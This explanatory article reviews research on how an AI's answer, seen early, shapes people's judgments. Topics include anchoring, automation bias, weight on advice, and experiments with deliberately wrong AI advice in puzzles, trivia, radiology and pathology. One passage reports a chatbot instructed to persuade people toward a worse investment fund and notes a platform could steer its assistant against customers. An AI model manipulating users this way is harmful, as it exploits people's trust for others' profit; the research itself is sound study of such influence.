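# How seeing an AI's answer first affects human judgment, and whether writing down one's own reasoning beforehand helps

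## What happens when someone asks an AI before deciding?

An AI system that answers questions in plain language can give someone a recommendation, and an argument for it, before they have thought about the question. Psychologists and computer scientists study how seeing an answer this early affects the person's own judgment, and whether forming a view first helps. They take much of their vocabulary from older research on estimation, advice between people, and automation in aircraft.

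Suppose a bakery owner is deciding whether to lease a second shop. She gives a chatbot the lease and a year of sales figures and asks whether to sign. It recommends signing and estimates a 60% chance that the new shop will cover its costs within a year, citing the busy street, the low initial rent and her ovens' spare capacity. She signs. If she had worked through the question alone, she would have put the chance at 40% and refused, mainly because her one experienced baker plans to leave in the spring. She hadn't told the chatbot about this, so its answer didn't account for it.

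The AI's answer changed her decision and also affected her reasons. The effect on her reasons shows when her business partner asks why she signed and she talks about the street, the rent and the ovens. Loss of reasons means that a person's own reasons for a decision never formed, were replaced by the AI's, or can no longer be told apart from the AI's. Her worry about the baker never formed because she had an answer before she started looking for problems.

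Either effect can occur without the other. She might have signed the lease anyway, but now explain the decision with the AI's reasons instead of her own. Or she might think the lease through, learn from the AI's reply that similar shops on that street do well, and change her mind knowing that this fact was why. She loses nothing in that case, and may well make a better decision. If she does lose track of her own reasons, the problem tends to appear later. When the rent rises in the second year, she has to decide whether to stay without knowing whether the low opening rent was her main reason for taking the shop or just a pleasant extra.

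### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring occurs when a value or answer seen early pulls a later judgment toward it more than the information in it justifies. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic demonstration in 1974. Participants watched a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100, which the experimenters had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Each participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

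Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the first value available, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. In one experiment, they gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in rising order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers, got a partial result that was larger or smaller depending on the order, and adjusted upward too little. A person's own hasty first answer can therefore serve as an anchor too, so answering before seeing the AI's answer isn't an obvious cure.

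The wheel gives unusually clear evidence of anchoring because its random number carries no information about Africa. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, contrasts it with asking whether Elvis Presley died before or after the age of 75, where a respondent might reasonably assume that the questioner chose 75 for a reason. An AI's answer usually carries information too, and researchers disagree about whether "bias" is the right word for being influenced by it. If the chatbot's 60% is based on good data about similar shops, the bakery owner should move their own estimate part of the way towards it, and only movement beyond that would count as anchoring.

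Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on computerised decision aids, Skitka divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it, as when a doctor overlooks a fracture because the software did not mark it. They make commission errors when they follow the aid without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, a doctor might prescribe the drug that the software suggests even though the patient's chart records an allergy to it.

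Anchoring and automation bias overlap, but anchoring requires a value, which can come from any source, even the spin of a wheel. Automation bias depends on the source being a machine, and it includes omissions, where the machine has given no value. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traced automation bias partly to attention, since people look less closely at what they believe a machine is already monitoring. They found it in both experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

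The European Union's AI Act now addresses automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, although it is far older than current AI and researchers had documented it well in aviation. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. For the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include areas such as education and asylum, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Awareness may not be enough if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions cannot prevent the bias.

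### Three orders of work

The bakery owner used the AI-first order, seeing the AI's answer before giving her own. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes this as a workflow in which the AI makes a recommendation and the person then accepts or declines it.

In the judgment-first order, a person gives an answer, sees the AI's, and may then revise. They don't have to defend their first answer. Software can impose this order by withholding the AI's recommendation until the person has entered an answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step to an interface that makes the user think before accepting advice. A compulsory delay is another form.

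A third arrangement, which researchers call a concurrent design, shows the AI's answer alongside the task, as when a radiologist opens a scan with the software's marks already on it. She may study the image before she looks at the marks or go straight to them, and because she gives only one answer, researchers can't tell from it which she did. They call the judgment-first order a sequential design.

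*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people's reliance on AI matches the quality of its advice. Twenty used a sequential design, in which people answer before seeing the advice, and four used a concurrent one, in which they see the advice from the start. Some used both. The sequential design is popular because researchers need a first answer to see whether people change their minds. This means most of these studies observed people who, unlike the bakery owner, had already committed to an answer. Asking for a first answer may alter what people do with the advice, so a result from one order needs checking before anyone applies it to the other.

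### Good advice, bad advice and what people do with it

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or not, which leaves four outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct decision in line with the AI | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Both terms describe what a person did, whatever the cause. Overreliance might come from anchoring, automation bias, or reasonable trust in a system that is right nine times out of ten but was wrong this time.

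Overreliance and underreliance have to be considered together, because a person who ignores every recommendation will never overrely on the AI but will also miss all of its good advice. Raees and Papangelis counted 13 studies that measured overreliance and only eight that measured underreliance, so there is better published evidence on whether a remedy makes people follow less bad advice than on whether it also makes them reject good advice.

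Counting how often people "follow" wrong AI advice can also overstate the AI's influence. If someone would have given the same wrong answer unaided, the usual method still counts it as overreliance, even though the advice didn't change their answer. One scheme in the review, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by scoring only the cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ in correctness. It measures how often people who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. This is a better measure, but it can only be used in studies that collected first answers.

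All of these labels also assume a known correct answer, which exists for the classification tasks used in most of the experiments. The lease decision has no known correct answer on Friday, and may not have one a year later, because luck can make a sensible choice fail or a foolish one succeed.

### How far advice moves an answer

For numerical judgments researchers use a finer measure, the weight on advice. It is the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

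$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If the bakery owner first writes 40, then sees the AI's 60 and settles on 50, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's answer, so the weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 40, 1 if she had adopted 60, and negative if she had moved away from the advice, say to 35. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula would divide by zero.

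Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) describe the standard judgment-first procedure in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. A participant estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then receives an adviser's figure and may revise the estimate. They note that averaging independent, well-meant estimates usually improves accuracy, which makes moving halfway toward the advice (a weight of 0.5) a natural benchmark, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way. The benchmark fits two estimates of roughly equal quality, but moving halfway is too little if the adviser is much better informed than the participant.

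An average weight can also mislead. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, warn, following earlier research on advice, that someone who ignores the advice on 70% of questions and adopts it fully on the other 30% will average 0.3 without ever having compromised. The spread of the individual values therefore matters as much as their mean. For yes-or-no decisions, where a person can't move partway toward the advice, researchers often measure the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer.

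The formula doesn't work when people see the AI's answer first, because they haven't made a first estimate. Asking the bakery owner afterwards what she would have said doesn't solve the problem, since she would already know the AI's answer was 60%. AI-first studies therefore need a comparison group that answers without the AI, with people assigned to the two groups at random. If the unaided group averages 40 and the group that saw a 60 averages 50, the advice shifted the second group's average by 10 points, but researchers can't tell which individuals it influenced.

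Another way around the problem is to show different groups different numbers, as Tversky and Kahneman did. The two anchors from their wheel were 55 points apart and the median estimates were 20 points apart, so the estimates differed by a bit over a third as much as the anchors. The same comparison with AI advice would show how much the AI's number changed people's estimates, but not how much of that change was justified by the information in the number. Studies of people's reasons also need a comparison group, because researchers can't tell whether people adopted the AI's arguments without knowing which arguments similar people give when they haven't read any.

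### A record made beforehand

One proposed remedy is to write something down before consulting the AI. A full prior record has three parts: the decision, the reasons for it and the reversal conditions, which state in advance what evidence or argument would justify changing the decision. The bakery owner's might read:

- Decision: refuse the lease. I put the chance of covering costs within a year at 40%.
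- Reasons: my only experienced baker leaves in the spring and I have no replacement. The rent goes up by a third in the second year.
- Reversal conditions: I would sign if I had hired another experienced baker before the opening, or if the landlord let me leave after twelve months without a penalty.

Her decision, with its number, is the first answer needed to calculate the weight on advice, and the judgment-first order requires nothing more. Her reasons give her something to compare with the account she gives her partner a month later. If that account no longer mentions the baker but now includes the ovens, she can see the change and ask herself whether anything she learned about the baker explains it.

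When the reply arrives, she can check it against her two reversal conditions. It mentions the street, the opening rent and the ovens, none of which meets either condition. She can still change her mind. The condition she wrote may have been too narrow, and the footfall on the street may be a good argument that she had not considered, in which case she can add it to the record as her reason for changing her mind. But the written conditions make it harder for her to drift from 40% to 60% without noticing that her original objection still stands.

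Her conditions have to be fairly specific to test the AI's recommendation. Almost any fluent recommendation would satisfy "I would sign if the prospects looked better." She also has to write her note before reading the reply. Even an honest note written afterward already draws on the AI's three arguments, and she has no way to separate their influence from her own thinking.

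## How far does an AI's answer move people's decisions?

Many experiments that compare people with and without an AI's help deliberately make the AI give wrong answers. If the AI were nearly always right, participants who copied its answers would give the same answers as those who solved the problems themselves.

### Questions with a known answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles in a university laboratory; 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a ChatGPT assistant built into the survey. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to about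 half of the puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to the rest, always with a short rationale.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with an AI assistant solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, so these averages probably understate the effect on someone who asks. When they asked, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

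Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's output with little scrutiny. Across their three experiments, participants who consulted the assistant and were given a wrong answer followed it 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. The 73% overstates the assistant's influence because it includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong. The 14-point drop in accuracy relative to the unaided group is a safer estimate.

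Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, looked at whether people answer at all. Their five experiments had 3,132 participants and used six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. After the first experiment, they stopped querying the model live and showed participants wrong answers it had already produced.

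In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments that scored correctness, when no money was at stake, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, the AI raised it from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

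Some of this is unsurprising. If a wrong answer is penalised no more than a blank, a person with no idea loses nothing by copying the AI's guess. The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse, because the AI group answered more questions than the unaided group and still got fewer right. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that some people must have given up answers they knew or could have reached. Wrong answers also became far more common. In the fourth experiment, again with no money at stake, the unaided group answered about 40% of the questions wrongly and left 32% unanswered, while the group with the AI answered about 87% wrongly and left 2% unanswered.

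In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants who had the assistant were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% for those without it, even though half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident than the others. They received no feedback during the experiment, so they had little chance to find out how they were doing.

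### Specialists

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether specialists catch an AI's wrong answers. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that was presented as an AI's. The researchers had actually chosen the ratings themselves, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong.

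When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at all three experience levels chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy rose with experience, from 20% in the inexperienced group to 25% in the moderately experienced group and 46% in the very experienced group. No one read the images without a suggestion, so the results don't show how much of the gap between 80% and 20% came from good suggestions helping and how much from bad ones doing harm.

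In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate to help them. Their performance improved overall, but the rate at which they abandoned a correct estimate after inaccurate AI advice was about 7%. The paper cites rates of 6% to 11% from earlier work in other medical fields.

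The pathologists' 7% isn't directly comparable with the much larger figures from the mammography study. Dratsch and colleagues reported accuracy on the images that came with wrong suggestions, while the 7% counts switches from right to wrong, which can happen only when the expert started out right and the AI was wrong. The 7% may also slightly overstate the AI's effect. Experts who look at the same slide twice don't always give the same number, and none of these experts made a second estimate without the AI, so a few of the switches might have happened anyway.

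Rosbach and colleagues also modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure. The expert's estimate had only slightly more weight than the AI's. They cite a similar result for general practitioners judging cancer risk with an AI's help, who gave its advice a mean weight of about 0.54. Both weights are well above the 0.3 that people typically give to advice. Rosbach and colleagues interpret their result as confirmation of anchoring. The weights do show that the AI had a lot of influence, but not whether it had too much, because equal weighting is roughly right by the averaging benchmark when two estimates are of similar quality.

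### Advice that people didn't ask for, or say they dislike

In most of these experiments, people could choose whether to consult the AI. Outside the laboratory, its answer often appears at the top of the page without being requested. In their last experiment, with 853 people, Marcoccia and colleagues tested this by displaying the AI's answer automatically. With no money at stake, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, a drop similar to the one seen when people had to request the advice.

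In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied whether it matters if people see an AI's text before or after other information. They used the summaries of customer reviews that Amazon shows on its product pages, reworded to be favourable or unfavourable but with the same structure. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either the AI summary or some of the customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other.

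The summaries moved opinion in the expected direction, and unfavourable ones moved it further. They influenced people who read them before the reviews more than people who read them afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two sources conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. The order of the summaries and reviews mattered even though everyone had first rated the product from its description. Participants rated imaginary purchases on a five-point scale with no correct answer, so the study can't show whether their judgments became more or less accurate.

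*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between two virtual index funds. One fund was better whatever happened, so choosing the other was clearly a mistake. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), 3,700 people took part, and the share who chose the better fund fell from 64% to 34% when a chatbot promoted the worse one. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share rose by more than 20 percentage points. People with a financial incentive to persuade also moved participants towards the fund they promoted, but less effectively than the chatbot did.

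This chatbot had instructions to persuade, so the 30-point drop is probably larger than the effect of simply reading a mistaken answer. Some participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank that could profit from their choice, but this warning did not measurably reduce its influence, according to a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026).

Disliking AI may affect whom people ask for advice, but it seems to do little to reduce the influence of an AI's answer once they have it. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) reports two experiments, with 138 and 578 people. Participants said whether they would prefer an AI or a human adviser, then played an investment game for real rewards with advice from one or the other. They used AI and human advice to a similar degree, whatever their preference. The three experiments in *AI Appreciation and Financial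 Advice* (2025), with 1,176 people, found an even wider gap between preference and behaviour. Participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's, yet most picked the professional when they could choose.

### Time pressure, rewards and experience

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. On one puzzle that they had to solve without the assistant, 33% of those with the time limit were right, compared with 47% of the others. People with the time limit consulted the AI slightly less often, and when it was wrong they followed it about as often (72% against 75%). They were less accurate mainly because they did worse on the puzzles in general, including at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Shaw and Nave also counted running out of time as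 a mistake.

The pathologists did give the AI's figure more weight on the half of their estimates that had a time limit. They did not abandon correct estimates more often under the limit, but when they did, their final estimates were further from the truth. Time pressure may have affected the puzzle-solvers differently because they had to spend some of their 30 seconds opening a chat and typing, while a pathologist could quickly shift an estimate a few points towards the number already on the screen.

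Rewards have a more consistent effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half of the design offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told participants immediately whether they were right. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | Without the AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

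Participants with rewards and feedback rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed slightly more of the right ones. That suggests they were judging the advice better rather than simply distrusting it more. But the gap between the last two columns narrowed only from 38 points to 36. The incentives made people better at the puzzles whatever the assistant did, but their success still depended heavily on whether it was right. Because participants received the rewards and feedback together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

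In the last three experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, answering pays only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the fourth experiment, participants saw a reminder of the rule at every question. Among people with access to the AI, the stakes cut the average number of requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, raised correct answers from 11% to 16% and raised the share of questions declined from 2% to 8%. People without the AI declined 41% under the same stakes. At these rates, a participant with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and one without it about three cents.

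The stakes raised people's willingness to decline by a few percentage points in both groups, although the researchers had expected the AI to weaken this effect. They conclude that people can still use their own judgment when they have a reason to, and that small sums leave most of the AI's effect in place. It is not known whether a larger loss or a threat to someone's reputation would reduce that effect more.

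In both groups of specialists, those with more experience relied less on the AI. Pathologists who had been more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it less. Those who were more confident during the AI-aided session relied on it more, so a specialist's confidence after reading the AI's figure may only reflect confidence in the AI. In the puzzle experiments, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers overall, and people who said they trusted AI were much more likely to. The researchers could not assign experience or trust at random, so other differences between people may explain some of these patterns.

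The question about trust was different from the one in the investment experiments, where preferring a human adviser made no difference. This may explain why the results seem to conflict. Someone can prefer to deal with a person and still believe that the AI's figures are sound, and that belief is probably what matters once they have seen the advice.

### Susceptibility and net harm

Experiments that give people deliberately wrong advice measure how far people go along with an AI when it is mistaken. Measuring net harm in ordinary use would also require knowing how often the AI is mistaken and how much it helps when it is right.

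Shaw and Nave's first experiment makes the difference easy to calculate. If a share *p* of the assistant's answers is right, the expected percentage of correct answers among people with access to it is

$$71.0\,p + 31.5\,(1 - p)$$

With half of the answers right this comes to 51.3%, so participants whose assistant was wrong half of the time still did somewhat better than the 45.8% that people managed alone. People would break even with an assistant that got about 36% of the puzzles right. This calculation assumes that people would treat an assistant's answers the same way whatever its record, but they might learn to ignore a poor assistant or stop checking a very good one, which would make its rare mistakes more harmful.

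There was no such compensation in the film experiments, because the AI was almost never right. Marcoccia and colleagues say they chose the model and the questions deliberately, to isolate how an available answer affects people. Newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered correctly, except on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. A person who copied one of those models would probably have scored well above the 27.5% that people scored without AI. No one has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, but it would do less harm if they did.

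Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, followed American investors on a wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. She linked their questions and the assistant's replies to their actual trades. Because investors started using the assistant at different times, she could compare changes in adopters' portfolios with changes over the same period among investors who had not adopted it. Adoption raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return that investors gave up through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with less diversified portfolios.

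These investors chose when to start using the assistant, and the comparison can't fully rule out that some may have done so because they had already decided to put their savings in order. Still, they were investing real money, the assistant had not been deliberately set up to give bad advice, and on average they ended up with better portfolios. Greubel and colleagues found that a chatbot could move people towards a better or worse index fund depending on its instructions. A platform could presumably use the same influence against its customers by telling its assistant to favour an expensive fund, and the experiment with the bank's chatbot gives little reason to think that a disclosure notice would protect them.

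## Is following the AI a bias or a sensible use of information?

Suppose the bakery owner would have put the new shop's chances at 40% on her own, but settles on 55% after reading the chatbot's estimate of 60%. Psychologists have several explanations for a shift like this. Only some of them imply that she made a mistake, and they lead to different predictions about when people will follow an AI.

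### Why people move towards an answer they have seen

She may have started at 60%, adjusted downwards for her doubts and stopped too soon, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed people do. Adjusting takes effort, so people with more time should move further from the AI's answer. The pathologists gave the AI's figure more weight under a time limit, which fits this prediction.

Or she may have treated the 60% as a hypothesis and looked for reasons it might be true. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand", and the hypothesis can be someone else's. This bias would lead a person who sees the AI's answer first to notice mostly the evidence that supports it, and a person who answers first to favor evidence for their own answer. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites research in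 which people became more certain when AI advice agreed with their initial judgment.

She may also have saved herself some work. If people follow an AI partly to save effort, they should check less when one is available and more when accuracy earns them money. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who felt they could rely on an AI consulted the evidence less, though the correlation was modest (−0.29). One who didn't trust it "had to check what it claimed". This pattern fits deference just as well, since people have little reason to check a source they believe. Marcoccia and colleagues saw fewer requests for advice when money was at stake, which also fits saving effort, but they did not record whether participants checked the AI's answers elsewhere.

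Finally, she may have reasoned that the chatbot has more information about new shops than she does. People who defer for this reason should follow an AI more when they believe it is accurate, and less when they have information it lacks. Seeing its answer early or late should make no difference.

### Judging a hypothesis that someone else has proposed

Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, tested whether the timing of advice from another person affects how people judge it. Students guessed the years of 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. Some saw another student's guess before making their own, and others saw it afterwards. All then judged the probability that the true year fell within a range around the other student's guess.

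By then both groups had the same information, so if they were simply weighing it, they should have been equally confident on average. In the first experiment, students who saw the guess first gave the range a 53.1% chance of containing the true year, and those who saw the guess afterwards gave it a 48.1% chance. The range contained the true year 18.5% of the time. The gaps in two more experiments were about three and six percentage points.

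In the third experiment, the researchers asked students who had already seen another student's guess to say what they would have guessed without it. The median distance between these guesses and the other student's was 20 years, compared with 55 years among students who had answered first. Koehler and Beauregard call this contamination. The students could not recover the view they would have had, and they took the closeness of the two guesses as a sign that the other student was right. In the second experiment, asking students to rate how much the other guess had influenced them did not remove the effect, even though the most common rating was the maximum.

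The bakery owner could make the same mistake. If she tried to recall what she would have thought without the chatbot, she might honestly say 50%, and be reassured that the chatbot's answer was so close. But the effect on the students' confidence was only a few points, and their adviser was another student with no special expertise.

### The case for anchoring and a reply to it

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, argue that an AI's answer works as an anchor. They start from Bayes' rule, which gives the rational way to revise the odds of something when new evidence arrives. For a yes-or-no question, their model is roughly

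$$\text{final odds} = (\text{evidence})^{\alpha} \times (\text{AI's answer})^{\beta} \times (\text{prior odds})^{\gamma}$$

Each term measures how strongly that item favours yes over no. For a perfectly rational person, all the exponents are 1. Anchoring on the AI means β is above 1, so the AI's answer counts for more than it should. Confirmation bias towards what the person already believed means γ is above 1.

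In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using details such as absences and past failures. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases on which this was true. Participants then judged 36 more cases while seeing the AI's predictions. The researchers had reversed eight correct predictions, so the AI was right on only 58% of these cases. People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case, and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. The researchers conclude that people start from the AI's answer and need time to move away from it. The statistical evidence that disagreement rose with time is weak, because the confidence interval barely excludes zero.

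The second experiment had 479 participants. The AI lacked three useful details about each student that participants could see. Participants who worked without the AI got 61.9% of the cases right, the AI got 60%, and the four groups that saw its predictions got between 61.0% and 61.9%. But on cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its prediction, participants without the AI got 61.8% right, while the groups with it got between 36% and 44%.

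Collins objects that following the AI was reasonable. The researchers had said it was 85% accurate, and the practice cases supported that claim. Acting on a false claim that you have good reason to believe is not a bias. He also points out that when the AI was right, the groups with it did much better than people alone, and that whatever made people follow fewer of its wrong predictions also made them follow fewer of its right ones. In the first experiment, the researchers could observe only whether people disagreed with the AI, so they couldn't tell whether someone was adjusting from an anchor or deferring to the AI when they saw no clear reason to disagree.

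The researchers' own model shows how much this objection matters. If participants are told that the AI is right 85% of the time, those who believe this and weigh its answer perfectly will multiply the odds in the answer's favour by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. If the AI is actually right only 60% of the time, they should multiply the odds by 1.5. Because 1.5 to the power of 4.3 is about 5.7, an observer who knew the true accuracy would calculate a β of about 4.3 and conclude that these participants were severely anchored, even though their only error was to believe the instructions.

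A comparison within the second experiment also supports deference as the explanation. Two groups had 25 seconds for cases on which the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the others, but only one group could see whether the AI's confidence was low or high. On the low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong, the group without this label got 37.5% right, compared with 36.4% for people who had 18 seconds for every case. The group with the label got 43.8% right, so knowing that the AI was unsure helped more than the extra seconds did. That was still far below the 61.8% that people got right on their own, but nobody had told the group that low-confidence predictions were right only half of the time.

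### When switching is the better bet

To say whether someone follows an AI too much, we need to know how much they should follow it. Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *c* and the AI does so with probability *a*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong.

They can disagree in two ways. The person is right and the AI wrong with probability *c*(1 − *a*), and the AI is right and the person wrong with probability (1 − *c*)*a*. So when they disagree, the chance that the person's own answer is right is

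$$\frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a) + (1-c)a}$$

With *c* = 0.70 and *a* = 0.85, this is 0.105/(0.105 + 0.255), or about 0.29. Over 100 such questions, the person and the AI would disagree on about 36, and the AI would be right on about 25 of those. Someone who always switched to the AI's answer would be right more often than someone who never did, yet an experiment would count the other 11 switches as overreliance.

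We can apply this to the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, where people alone were right 61.9% of the time. When a participant disagreed with the AI and believed it was 85% accurate, they should have concluded that their own answer had only a 22% chance of being right. The AI's true accuracy was 60%, which made the chance 52%, so they had nothing to gain by switching.

The formula assumes independent errors, but a person and an AI may make the same mistakes, perhaps because the same clue misleads both. In that experiment, people who never saw the AI's predictions still agreed with 62.3% of them, whereas independent errors would have produced only about 52% agreement. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, whichever is more accurate overall is still more likely to be right, because shared mistakes never produce disagreement. But shared mistakes make agreement weaker evidence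 that an answer is right. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 85%, and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 93% of the time. With the same accuracies, if they were both right on 65 questions out of 100 and both wrong on 10, it would be right only 87% of the time. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes earlier research on radiologists whose judgments best fitted a model in which they ignored the overlap between their errors and the AI's.

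People can also misjudge *c*. Someone who is right 70% of the time might believe they are right 90% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI that is right 85% of the time, they would calculate a 61% chance that their own answer was right and keep it, although such answers would be right only 29% of the time. An AI can also distort people's beliefs about their own accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after it was gone.

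Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to a particular decision. The chatbot may be better than the bakery owner at forecasting the success of new shops in general, but it didn't know that her baker was leaving. That may make her more likely than usual to be right on this question, and the chatbot less likely. She could tell it about the baker and ask again.

### When people follow too little

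Collins argues that people more often move too far from an AI's answer than stay too close to it. He cites a review of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. But this could also happen if people followed an AI that was worse than they were. His reanalysis of another experiment gives more direct evidence, from people who had chosen to use a statistical model's forecasts. One group could change some of the forecasts and made them less accurate on average, while another group's adjustments made no difference to accuracy.

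Kovach and colleagues found clearer evidence that people underuse an AI's advice. Their 377 participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their estimate. First estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases, and final estimates in 66.2%. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so participants would have been right more often if they had always accepted its verdict.

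About half of the participants learned how accurate the AI was, but they revised their estimates much as the others did. This is at most weak evidence against deference, because both groups ended up believing that the AI was right about two-thirds of the time. Participants who thought it was more accurate did give it more weight. Kovach and colleagues also warn that when people don't know how an AI produces its recommendations, no single amount of revision is correct. Almost any revision is rational under some assumption about the AI, although someone who is already completely certain should not revise at all.

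Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, investigated why people underuse an AI's predictions. They asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true. Participants got 73.5% right, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI. They did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain, but would have done better to copy it when its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

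People might respond too weakly to an AI's answer because they trust the AI too little or because they trust themselves too much. To find out which, the researchers ran a second experiment in which participants judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. They used the unaided judgments to estimate how informative people's own knowledge was, then calculated how a perfect reasoner would have combined it with the AI's probability. Perfect reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. This overconfidence also appeared in the first experiment, where 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

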